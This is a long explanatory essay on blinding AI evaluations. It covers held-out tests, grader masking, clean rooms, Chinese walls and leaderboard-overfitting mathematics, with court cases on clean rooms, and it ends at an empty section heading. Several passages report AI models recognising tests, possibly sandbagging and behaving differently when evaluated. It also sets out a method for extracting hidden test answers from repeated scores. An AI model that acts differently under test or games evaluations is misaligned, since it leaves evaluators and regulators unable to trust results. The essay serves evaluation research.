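# Can AI evaluation teams be kept truly blind to the systems and data they test?

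## What it means to blind an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers, regulators and buyers rely on the results when deciding whether to release, restrict or buy a system. Blinding an evaluation means keeping someone who takes part in it from knowing a fact that could bias the result. The idea comes from medicine, but lawyers, bankers and software engineers have their own ways of keeping information from people who should not have it.

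One example is AILuminate, a safety test for general-purpose chatbots run by MLCommons, a nonprofit association that builds standard tests for AI. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0. Three outside suppliers wrote prompts meant to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers in 12 categories, from violent crime to unqualified financial advice. MLCommons drew two sets at random from the same pool: 12,000 practice prompts, which developers can have on request, and 12,000 official prompts, which stay confidential. Software sends the official prompts to the chatbot and collects the answers. A panel of language models judges whether each answer violates a written standard, and human raters check a small share. The percentage of violating answers determines the chatbot's grade, from Poor to Excellent.

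The participants therefore include item writers (the suppliers), graders (the panel and the raters), the developer who built the chatbot, and the chatbot itself, whose role is roughly that of a patient in a drug trial. Many evaluations also have auditors, who conduct open-ended investigations of a system instead of scoring answers to fixed questions. Any of these participants could know something that spoils the result.

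### Four things an evaluator can hide

The official AILuminate prompts are a held-out test set, meaning that the evaluator keeps them from the developer and out of the model's training data. This guards against contamination, which occurs when test questions, answers or close variants appear in the material used to train or tune the model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare contamination to a student peeking at the exam paper. Secrecy about the marking matters too. MLCommons does not disclose which models sit on its grading panel, because a developer who had the panel could use it as a filter and earn a perfect score with a chatbot that was not perfectly safe. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give a simpler case. A developer who knows that the evaluator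 will count only true positives can raise that number by letting every other measure get worse.

When the questions are hidden, outsiders cannot check whether they are any good, and neither can the people who know the system best. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff on an audit by ARC, the evaluation group now called METR. The staff realised only when they read the final report that they could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if they had known more about the approach. MLCommons partly addresses the problem by publishing a tenth of its practice set, so that anyone can see what kinds of questions the test contains.

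Graders may not need to know whose answer they are reading. Identity masking hides which system or company produced an output, which guards against conscious or unconscious favouritism. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) defines this bias as the measurable gap between the scores graders give with the model's name hidden and with it shown. Identities also need to be hidden from language models that act as graders, since they tend to favour their own output. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) hid identities from three such judges, which scored 1,602 runs by nine models on scientists' real requests. MLCommons addresses favouritism differently, using a jury of several graders so that no single one can skew the result in its maker's favour.

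The protocol in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) is unusually thorough. The psychiatrists who rated the transcripts did not know which system had produced each one, what the researchers expected to find, or that the transcripts came in pairs from the same scenario. The researchers also replaced names with random codes and removed formatting markers and length data.

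Masking costs little money, but it makes an evaluation somewhat less realistic. If formatting is part of what a user sees, graders who never see it are judging a slightly different product. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, warns of a similar trade-off in medicine, where blinding patients and carers makes a trial less like ordinary care, in which people know what they are taking. It also says that blinding matters most for subjective outcomes such as pain and is unlikely to matter when assessors record deaths. By that reasoning, masking should matter a good deal when a grader decides whether advice was harmful, and hardly at all when a program checks whether code runs.

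In a blind audit, the team is not told what flaw anyone suspects and does not know whether the system has one at all. This helps keep the auditors' expectations from skewing the results. An auditor whose client has mentioned flattery will look for flattery, count borderline cases as flattery, and perhaps not look for anything else. A blind audit also tests the audit method, because a team that finds the flaw cannot have relied on a tip.

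Ignorance can make auditors worse at their job, though. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a drawing package for documents. The drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many like it, and an auditor can't check that without seeing the data. The Future of Life Institute (2026) points to METR's preliminary test of OpenAI's o3 model. METR said it had limited access to information about the model and warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" (sandbagging is deliberate underperformance). In both cases, the missing information was background, which a company can share without naming the flaw it suspects.

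Concealment of any kind works poorly with red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its failures. Attackers improve by watching how the system responds. In a side study for AILuminate, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. Each round of such an attack passes through the system, so a developer that hosts the system can read the attack.

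The last party to blind is the model. If it behaves better under test than in use, the result is as worthless as Volkswagen's emissions results. Software in the cars detected tests from the steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and let the emission controls underperform at all other times. Bucknall and colleagues suspect that Volkswagen could do this only because it knew the test procedure in detail. A language model may be able to recognise a test without such help from its maker. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations (413) and which from real use (333). Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76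 and 0.89, and the newest release in each commercial family scored highest.

Those figures measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they raise the question on their own during a task and act on the answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models say they are being tested, their behaviour changes little. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Both can be true, since a small effect across several models does little to reassure someone who has to vouch for one of them. Disguising a test well is also hard. Prompts recorded from real, unknowing users would be the natural disguise, but Ghosh and colleagues judged those almost impossible to use, given users' privacy and the nature of the prompts.

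### Two meanings of "double-blind"

In medicine, "double-blind" usually means that neither the patient nor the person who assesses the patient knows which treatment the patient received, but researchers use the term loosely. A survey cited in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asked researchers from 200 "double-blind" trials whom they had blinded, and they gave 18 different combinations. In *Who knew?*, Lang and Stroup (2020) counted 11 groups of people whom a trial could blind, which makes 55 possible pairs. They propose dropping the word "double" and using a "Who Knew" table that lists, for each group, what information the researchers withheld, how they withheld it, and whether the group remained unaware of it.

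Recent AI work uses "double-blind" in a different sense from medicine. When Isaac and colleagues announced a "double-blind" test of one of Google's Gemini models in 2026, they meant that the evaluator could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and that Google could not see the prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) also calls this mutual secrecy, which is the better name because nobody in the arrangement has to be blind in the medical sense. In the Gemini test, staff of AVERI, an evaluation institute, graded the answers, and AVERI knew whose model it was testing.

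Bucknall and colleagues put the problem behind mutual secrecy in set notation. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. There is a privacy problem when

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$$

that is, when the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. Model weights and training data often fall in that overlap. Swap the roles and the condition becomes $P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$. When both hold, the problem is mutual. Test prompts get into the evaluator's side of the conflict by a back door. The owner has no need to read them, but does want proof that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the easiest proof is to watch what the evaluator types. Nothing in the definition concerns bias in anyone's judgement, which is the entire purpose of blinding in a drug trial.

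### Three borrowed practices

A clean room separates people who have studied a protected product from people who build a substitute for it, so that the company can show a court that nobody copied. In the 1980s Phoenix Technologies wanted its own version of IBM's BIOS, the roughly eight kilobytes of code that started up a personal computer. One team read IBM's code and described everything it did, without quoting any of it. A second team, which had never seen the code, wrote a new BIOS from that description. In clean rooms, a lawyer usually checks the specification for protected material before the second team receives it.

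An ethical wall, or screen, restricts the flow of information between groups within a single firm. A law firm whose clients have opposed interests bars the lawyers on one matter from seeing the files of the other or discussing it with the colleagues who handle it. Banks put the same barrier between advisers who know of a coming takeover and traders who could profit from it. The people on both sides still share an employer, and often a building and computer network. An AI company that writes secret tests for its own models needs a similar wall between the staff who hold the questions and those who train the model.

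A blinded trial hides who got which treatment from the people whose beliefs could affect the outcome. Benjamin Franklin is credited with the first one. He blindfolded his subjects so that they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, a fashionable cure of the time, and showed it to be a sham. Modern trials use placebos, such as one made to match a niacin tablet in taste, colour and size. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guide for planning trials, when people know the treatment, assessors may measure its effects differently, carers may adjust doses or add other treatments, and patients may drop out.

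### Blindness is not independence

Blindness concerns what an evaluator knows, while independence concerns who pays, appoints and can dismiss the evaluator, and who decides what happens to the result. AILuminate has a good deal of blindness but less independence. It keeps its official prompts secret from developers, but employees of Google and Meta helped write its founding paper, those companies' systems were among the first that MLCommons graded, and companies that sponsored the work could choose to have their systems included. Conversely, a government institute may be entirely independent but not blind at all, because it has full access to a model's weights, training records and known weaknesses.

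The psychiatric study had separate rules for independence and blinding. It excluded raters who had helped to develop the system, then hid the systems' identities from the remaining raters. *Audit Cards* (2025), a checklist for describing an evaluation, likewise has separate entries for which documents the auditors received and whether the company had paid them before.

Blinding and independence cannot replace each other, because they prevent different abuses. A masked grader on the developer's payroll cannot favour the developer when scoring individual answers, but the developer can still choose the test, bury a bad result or hire someone else next year. Blinding also does not stop a developer from restricting or refusing access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) stresses that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Bucknall and colleagues add that outside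 evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, so a developer who dislikes the terms can walk away.

### How barriers leak

Leakage is any passage of information across a barrier, deliberate or accidental. The obvious route is through people, who change jobs, talk to former colleagues and remember what they have read. The appendix to the AILuminate paper also lists the risk that a supplier sells the same prompts to several organisations, which MLCommons forbids by contract. A contract gives grounds for complaint after a leak, but it doesn't make people forget what they have seen.

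Documents are even easier to pass on. A developer who has the practice prompts can train a model on them. MLCommons drew the practice and official sets from one pool, so the practice prompts resemble the secret ones in style and subject. A model trained this way could score better on the official test without having seen any of its questions, and without becoming much safer outside the test.

For commercial models, shared systems are the most important route by which test questions can leak. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's servers sends every question to the developer in readable form. Some developers offer not to retain the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify this. Because of this risk, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully hidden questions.

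People can also work out what a blind was meant to hide. Patients guess from side effects that they are taking the real drug, and graders may recognise a model by its prose after its name has been removed. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this when they had six models rate how test-like one another's transcripts from real use seemed. Every judge, whatever its maker, rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the least test-like, and the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Replacing as many as the last nine messages did not remove the effect. The judges were not trying to name the author, so the result doesn't measure how often a grader would guess correctly, but it does show that a model's style remains after its label is removed.

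The hardest route to close is the test's own result, because a test has to produce a score, a grade or a report, and each carries some information about the hidden questions. Without a limit on how many times a developer may take the test, the developer can change the model, resubmit it and learn from the difference in the score. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and then published the best. The AILuminate appendix includes a strict limit on attempts among its possible safeguards, but MLCommons had not adopted it for version 1.0.

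## How much a barrier leaks through the results it lets out

Leaks through files are the easiest to stop, because a computer can check every request to open a file. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) sets out the rules such a computer would need, with a focus on analysts at financial firms who advise competing companies. "Chinese wall" is an older name for an ethical wall.

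### The wall as a set of rules

The Brewer–Nash model sorts files by company and groups competing companies into conflict classes. Oil companies might form one class and banks another. Under the reading rule, an analyst may open a file if they have already opened files from the same company, or if they have opened nothing in that company's class. An analyst who starts with Oil Company A can later read a bank's files, but never Oil Company B's. Each analyst's restrictions depend on what they have already read and are not assigned in advance.

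Suppose an AI evaluation firm holds files on two rival labs, A and B. Ana, a tester, has read Lab A's training records and its list of known weaknesses, so the system blocks her from Lab B's files, and her colleague Ben tests Lab B instead. Brewer and Nash proved that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class, meaning its largest group of competing companies. An evaluator with five rival labs as clients therefore needs at least five testers, and more if it wants a second person to check any of them.

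The reading rule leaves a gap because Ana and Ben may both read the hospital's files. If Ana pastes Lab A's weaknesses into the hospital's folder, Ben can read them while he tests Lab B. The writing rule prevents this by letting people write to a company's files only if they have read no other company's confidential files. Sandhu (*Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, 1992) objected that this makes the system nearly unusable, since anyone who has read two companies' files can no longer write anything. He proposed applying the limit to each login instead of each person. Ana could log in as either Lab A's tester or the hospital's tester, and no program running under one login could access the other client's files.

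Neither version covers what Ana remembers or says. The Brewer–Nash system counts only information the user has opened on the computer, so a tester who joined from Lab A's staff last week has no recorded access. Sandhu pointed out that a consultant who wants to leak can telephone a newspaper. Ana could also leak information without meaning to, for example by asking Ben over lunch whether he has tried the attack that worked well last month.

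The model also exempts "sanitized" information, which analysts have disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. Brewer and Nash assumed this is possible with enough data to prevent anyone from working backwards, but with few companies it often isn't. If the evaluator publishes the average failure rate of Labs A and B, each lab can use its own rate to work out the other's. Published scores can leak information about the evaluator's secret questions in the same way, because each score summarizes the results on them.

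### What a score gives away

A test score is an estimate of how a model would do on an endless supply of similar questions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound on the error of such estimates. If a developer fixes $k$ models before seeing any results, and the evaluator runs them all on $n$ items, the chance that any score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Setting that chance equal to $\delta$ and solving gives

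$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 400 models, 1,000 items and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 7 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a single model and 9.4 for a million. Testing many models on the same questions makes the estimates only a little less accurate, as long as nobody uses one result to design the next model.

Developers normally do use earlier results, and then the bound no longer applies. In an extreme case, a developer who knows nothing about the subject submits $k$ randomly filled answer sheets for a test of $n$ yes/no items.

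1. A random sheet gets half the items right on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For 1,000 items that is 1.6 points.
2. The developer reverses every answer on any sheet that scored below half, so that a 48% sheet becomes a 52% sheet. A bell-shaped quantity lies on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations from its mean, so the average score is now $\tfrac12 + 1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$, or 51.3%.
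3. The developer then takes a majority vote of the sheets on each item. Each sheet is right with a probability of 51.3%, so the expected number of correct votes out of 400 is 205, with a standard deviation of about 10.
4. The majority is right whenever the correct votes exceed 200. The expected count is above that by 5 votes, or half a standard deviation. In general the lead is $\sqrt{2k/\pi n}$ standard deviations, so the expected accuracy is

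$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. For 400 sheets and 1,000 items it comes to 69%. On fresh questions, the same method would score 50%.

The final score overstates the developer's knowledge by 19 points, although the luckiest of the 400 random sheets would probably have scored only about 55%. With 4,000 sheets, the final score reaches 94%. Blum and Hardt simulated a similar attack that discards the losing sheets instead of reversing them. They used 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attacker's public score was much better than chance, while accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed near 50%.

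The developer does not need to see the questions. A model could use an arbitrary fixed rule to turn the letters of each question into a yes or no, and a final model could take the vote of 400 such rules. The more ordinary version happens without bad intent, when a team repeatedly makes small changes to its model and keeps the ones that raise the score. Some of those changes raise the score only by luck, and keeping them leads to what researchers call adaptive overfitting.

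### Ways to limit the leak

An evaluator can limit the leak by allowing fewer attempts or giving less detail in each reply. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why both help. If the evaluator's replies can take only a few forms, the developer can respond with only a few different models, and the bound for models fixed in advance can cover all of them. With ten attempts, each answered "pass" or "fail", there is one possible first model, two possible second models, four possible third models and so on, which makes 1,023 in all. The table applies this reasoning to ten attempts at a 1,000-item test, again with $\delta = 0.05$.

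| What the developer learns after each attempt | Models the bound must cover | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all ten are finished | 10 | 5.5 points |
| Pass or fail | 1,023 | 7.3 points |
| One of five grades | about 2.4 million | 9.6 points |
| The exact score | about $10^{27}$ | 18 points |

These are worst-case guarantees. With ten attempts, the random-sheet trick gains only about 3 points. Ten attempts with a pass-or-fail reply therefore seem acceptable on a test of this size, but hundreds of attempts with exact scores do not.

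Mild rounding does little to stop the attack. If the evaluator rounds the 400 scores to the nearest 5 points, the attack still reaches about 67%, because roughly one sheet in nine falls outside the middle band and those sheets are the most informative. Rounding to the nearest 10 points would nearly stop it, since on average fewer than one sheet in 400 would fall outside the band. Even then, a developer whose model is close to the boundary between two rounded scores could learn from small changes. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded to five decimal places when Blum and Hardt wrote, which is far too fine to hinder the attack.

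Blum and Hardt's own defence, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so a team can receive only a limited number of new scores however often it submits. The random-sheet attack soon stops producing new scores, because each improvement makes the next one less likely. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle photo competition through a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically, the rankings barely changed, so the defence would have done almost no harm to honest competitors.

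The Ladder's mathematical guarantee is weaker than its performance in those trials. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the error is at most a constant times $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. Even without the constant, that is 23 points for 400 submissions and 1,000 items, and reducing it to 5 points takes well over 100,000 items. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the rate to about $1/n^{0.4}$ by adding randomness, and showed that improving it further would also mean progress on a harder problem that has been unsolved for years. The guarantee also assumes one account per developer. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A lab could weaken the protection in the same way by submitting through subsidiaries or friendly customers.

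Dwork and colleagues proposed a different method, the reusable holdout. The developer has a practice set, and the evaluator keeps a secret set drawn from the same source. When the developer submits a model, an algorithm compares its scores on the two sets. It tells the developer only that the scores are close or, if they differ, gives a figure with random noise added. The noise limits how much any single secret item affects the reply, so the developer cannot gradually reconstruct the answers. The number of questions the system can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the secret set, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

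This would suit a test like AILuminate, whose practice and official prompts come from one pool. A developer who had trained on the practice prompts would show a gap between the two scores and use up some of the allowance. The evaluator would give most developers no new number, which may be hard to justify to anyone who wants a league table.

The surest defence is to use fresh questions. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on items for which the organiser has never reported a score. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, suggests keeping several test sets and turning each into practice material after a round. Both methods require more questions, which is a minor problem when the questions are photographs but a serious one when a biologist or a lawyer has to write each one.

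### Why real contests showed so little overfitting

If the theory describes ordinary behaviour, adaptive overfitting should be common in competitions. In 2019 Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for it in 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, on which contestants see their scores throughout the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner at the end. A gap between the two scores therefore measures overfitting.

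The researchers found little overfitting to the public test sets. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, public and private scores rose together almost one for one. The organisers of the remaining contest confirmed that their split was not properly random. Among the top tenth of submissions, there were large gaps between public and private scores in two more contests. One used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other had a public test set of 90 items. In the other contests, the gap was typically under one percentage point.

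Large test sets explain only part of this. The busiest contest received 35,247 submissions on about 249,000 public items. By the formula above, a single attacker submitting that many random answer sheets could have reached 62% on yes/no questions without knowing any answers. Nobody did, so the contestants' behaviour must account for much of the result. Blum and Hardt had suggested a reason four years earlier. People who use the score only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats the last one are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

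Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original procedure. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% on ImageNet, but the models' ranking barely changed. Most of the fall is explained by a difference between the old and new images, not by overfitting.

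Fregonara and colleagues then deliberately overfitted to the test. They trained 36,000 small models on five tasks, trying 30 random training settings at a time and picking the settings that did best on the test itself. On average this raised scores by between 0.08 and 2.8 points, depending on the task and the type of model. When they tuned every model this way, the rankings hardly changed, with one neighbouring pair swapping places on each of two tasks. When they tuned only one model on the test, it gained at least one place in 18 of the 40 combinations of model type and task. A determined developer would gain more than random search does, because each random trial ignores the results of earlier ones.

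These findings are good evidence that honest researchers rarely overfit much by accident, but weaker evidence about companies that sell AI models. A Kaggle contestant gains nothing from a flattering public score, since the private one decides the prize, whereas an AI company often benefits directly from its public score. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, note that a leaderboard place brings market position, investment and regulators' attention. Equal treatment is also doubtful when some companies can privately test many variants and publish the best.

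Stable rankings are also less reassuring in a safety test than in a contest. A buyer choosing between two models needs to know which is better, but a regulator deciding whether a model gives too much dangerous advice needs an accurate measure of how much it gives. In the re-made image tests, the models kept their order but their scores changed.

### Hidden tests chosen at random

A developer can also exploit a test without learning any of its answers, by finding out which skills it covers and neglecting the rest. Truong and colleagues address this in two papers. One of them, *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues), argues that evaluators should hide a test's content (the questions, answer keys and scoring rules) but publish its design (what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so). Their model is the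 SAT, the American college entrance test. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

Some researchers want everything public, because any hidden part can conceal bias. They would deal with contamination by constantly adding new tests. Others want everything secret, because models can memorise whatever they are exposed to. The compromise is to publish a test's design and hide its content, but it is unclear where scoring belongs. Truong and colleagues list the scoring rules as content to hide, but elsewhere include scoring criteria in the design to publish, so an evaluator has to choose between the two.

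*Strategic Evaluation* models the case for secrecy as a game. Society cares about a finite set of tasks, each weighted by its importance $\mu$. The evaluator can test only some of them, and the developer may know of others. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks, the developer builds the model with the best expected score, and the evaluator runs the test. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list that omits some tasks, there are always cases in which the developer's best model is not the best one for society.

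Now suppose that the evaluator keeps its list secret and draws one task from it at random. The developer can only go by its belief $\tilde\pi$ about which tasks might come up. The main theorem limits how far the resulting model falls short of the best possible one:

$$\text{shortfall} \le 4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi)$$

Here $B$ is the largest gap between any two models on any task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's belief is from society's weights, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If society cares equally about ten tasks and the developer thinks all ten are equally likely to appear, the distance is zero and the developer builds the model society wants. This holds even if the evaluator is bluffing and can test only six of the ten, because the developer overestimates how many tasks the evaluator can test.

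The theorem is informative only when the distance is below 0.25. At 0.25 or more, the formula's bound is at least $B$, which the shortfall can never exceed anyway. A developer who correctly guesses which six tasks the evaluator holds has a belief at distance 0.4, where the theorem guarantees nothing.

Repeated testing helps the developer guess. Suppose the evaluator reveals $s$ of the $N$ tasks in each round. If the developer knows every task and starts with beliefs that match society's weights, the shortfall after $t$ rounds is at most $4B \cdot st/(st+N)$. With 400 tasks and eight revealed per round, this limit becomes useless after about 17 rounds, or four months of a weekly leaderboard. Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes each score noisier. The remedy is to keep correcting the mix of tasks, using incident reports, audits and complaints to find what the test has missed.

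Truong and colleagues simulated this using 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. The simulation used 400 tasks spanning eight skills, and the evaluator knew four of those skills. Without corrections, the shortfall kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With regular corrections, it rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating slowly, a combination the researchers describe as the default for many benchmarks.

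No real developer took part in the simulation. The theory also depends on developers' beliefs, which an evaluator usually can't measure, and on new tasks arriving faster than developers learn the old ones. HELM, Stanford's public collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year.

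## How courts have tested clean rooms, law-firm screens and filter teams

For forty years, courts have decided whether barriers between people worked. Usually one side says its staff never saw or never used the protected information, and the other side says they did. Because judges can't directly check what people saw or remember, they rely on how the firm set up the barrier, its records, sworn testimony, and how closely the finished work resembles the original.

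### NEC v. Intel: a clean room built for the trial

In December 1984 the Japanese electronics company NEC asked a court in California to declare that its new V20 and V30 chips did not infringe Intel's copyright. The dispute was about microcode, the instructions inside a processor that control which transistors switch to carry out a command. NEC's chips ran the same commands as Intel's 8086 and 8088, the processors of the first IBM personal computers, but used microcode written by NEC's own programmer, Hiroaki Kaneko. Intel countersued two months later, alleging that NEC had copied its microcode.

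NEC had a licence to use Intel's microcode in older chips, and both sides agreed that it had access to the microcode. It never claimed that a wall had separated Kaneko from that code. The first judge to hear the case found that the older chips were bit-for-bit copies of Intel's (Ingram, 1986, *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp*). NEC argued that the hardware left a programmer very little choice. Copyright protects the expression of an idea and not the idea itself, so two programs can look alike without unlawful copying if an idea can be expressed in only one or two ways. The judge who eventually decided the case placed the burden of showing such constraints on the alleged infringer (Gray, 1989, *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp*).

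*Current Cases* (Brock, 1989) sets out Intel's five arguments. First, Intel argued that Kaneko was too inexperienced to have written such a complicated program so quickly and with so few notes. Second, NEC had admitted copying. Third, errors in Intel's microcode had turned up in NEC's. Fourth, NEC's microcode barely used the newer hardware on its chip, as one would expect of code taken from an older design. Fifth, several sequences, including the one that resets the processor, were too similar to be a coincidence.

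NEC answered with an experiment. It hired an engineer who had seen neither company's microcode, gave him the hardware and asked him to write his own. When the hearings ended in 1988, Tech Monitor reported that NEC thought the engineer's code very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences.

Judge Gray sided with NEC. He called the clean-room microcode "compelling evidence" that constraints explained the similarities between NEC's version and Intel's. Those similarities were greatest in the short routines, where an engineer has the least freedom, and one short sequence was identical in NEC's version and the clean-room version. Intel's expert had written in his notes that he needed to examine the longer routines to find any meaningful evidence of copying. Taking the microcode as a whole, Gray concluded that an ordinary observer would not recognise NEC's as taken from Intel's.

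The clean-room engineer served as a control group. Patients on a placebo show how many people would have recovered without the drug, and his version showed how much similarity would have arisen without copying. But there was only one such engineer, so nobody could tell how much independent versions vary. His work also answered some of Intel's arguments better than others. Constraints explain why two engineers find the same short solution, but they explain a shared mistake less well, and the obvious check is to see whether the isolated engineer makes it too. Similarity between the versions also doesn't explain why Kaneko kept so few notes.

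Gray ruled on 7 February 1989 that copyright covers microcode and that NEC had not infringed. He also ruled that Intel had forfeited its copyright, because about three million chips, or 10.6% of the total, had shipped without a copyright notice and Intel had been slow to correct this. NEC would therefore have won without the experiment. NEC also won despite having had access to Intel's code, so Tech Monitor went too far in concluding that makers of compatible chips would probably have to show that their engineers had no access to the original. Some companies still used clean rooms as a precaution. According to Slater, AMD's 486SX processors already contained clean-room microcode when a jury confirmed, in a separate case, that AMD could use Intel's microcode.

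The 1989 trial was the second attempt. In September 1986 Judge Ingram had upheld Intel's copyrights but had not yet decided whether NEC had infringed them. A month later, NEC's lawyers told him that his financial disclosure form listed an investment club that owned 60 Intel shares. His stake was worth about $80. He resigned from the club, and his colleague Judge Schwarzer refused to disqualify him in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* (1987). NEC appealed. On 16 December 1987, while the appeal was pending, Ingram stepped down from the case and vacated his rulings. The Ninth Circuit then dismissed the appeal as moot in *NEC Corporation v. United States District Court for Northern District of California* (1988), and no higher court found a legal error in the 1986 ruling.

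Schwarzer wrote that unless a judge knows he owns part of a company in the case, "he has no incentive to favor that party". That seems right, but it depends on proving what someone did not know, and Schwarzer thought it unseemly to question a judge under oath about his state of mind. He also noted that the form had been public since May 1986 and that NEC had inspected it only in October, after losing. A party that finds a conflict early could keep quiet and use it later to escape a bad result. AI evaluators could avoid this by requiring everyone to declare their interests, and raise any objections to them, before the first score comes out.

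### Altai: rewriting code after a leak

*Computer Associates v. Altai*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 1992, began with an undisputed leak. In 1984 a programmer named Arney left Computer Associates for a smaller rival, Altai, and took the source code of a component called ADAPTER. He used it to write a similar component for Altai, OSCAR 3.4, about 30% of which came from ADAPTER. Altai's management learned of this in 1988, when Computer Associates sued.

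On its lawyers' advice, Altai locked away Arney's copies, excluded him from the project and gave the work to eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR 3.4. They worked from a description of the services the program needed from the operating system. They finished a new version, OSCAR 3.5, in about six months, and Altai gave it to its existing customers for free.

The courts judged the two versions separately. Altai had to pay $364,444 over version 3.4, but version 3.5 did not infringe. Under the appeals court's method, a court breaks a program down into levels, from its general purpose to its individual instructions. At each level, it sets aside whatever copyright does not protect, such as ideas and features dictated by efficiency or compatibility, and compares what is left. This comparison decided the case in favor of version 3.5, because the separation had left it with virtually no lines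 of code that matched ADAPTER and only a few minor similarities.

Altai set up its barrier after the leak, but it still worked because the company could find eight people who had not been exposed to the leaked code. The barrier's weak point was the manager who organised the rewrite. He had recruited Arney and had once worked at Computer Associates himself, although the courts accepted that he had apparently never seen the code.

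### Evidence, not a legal requirement

For a few months in 1992, it looked as if American law might require clean rooms. Engineers at Accolade, which made game cartridges for Sega's Genesis console, had disassembled Sega's code to find out what the console needed, turning its machine instructions back into a form that people can read. In April, a trial judge ruled against Accolade and remarked that it could have used a clean room. Koball objected in *Sega Decision Challenge* that the first team in a clean room often has to disassemble the product to write the specification, which makes the same kind of intermediate copy that the judge had just condemned.

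The appeals court reversed the key part of the decision in August, as Belgard reported. It held that disassembly is fair use when a company has a legitimate reason for it and no other way to reach the unprotected parts of a program. A company can therefore win without a clean room, as Connectix did in the same court in 2000 after its engineers disassembled Sony's PlayStation code directly while writing an emulator.

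A company that uses a clean room can still lose in court. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), guidance from a working group of trade-secret lawyers, describes a clean room as a way to reduce risk and document independent work. It warns that following every recommendation does not by itself make a clean room effective. A judge or jury decides each case on its facts.

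The guidance recommends a written protocol that names the clean team, the "dirty team" (people who have seen the protected material), the manager and anyone who monitors what passes between the teams. Participants may also sign an acknowledgement of the rules. The protocol can describe the protected information without disclosing it, so that people know what to avoid. An AI evaluator that publishes a test's design but hides its questions could likewise tell the developer's staff which kinds of leaked material not to collect.

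The Sedona lawyers also warn that if a company relies in court on a clean room run by its lawyers, it may have to hand over communications with them that would otherwise stay private. They suggest using one set of lawyers for the work that may have to be disclosed and another for everything else. Held-out tests present a similar difficulty, because an evaluator may have to reveal some of its questions to prove that they stayed secret.

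### chardet: can an AI model be a clean team?

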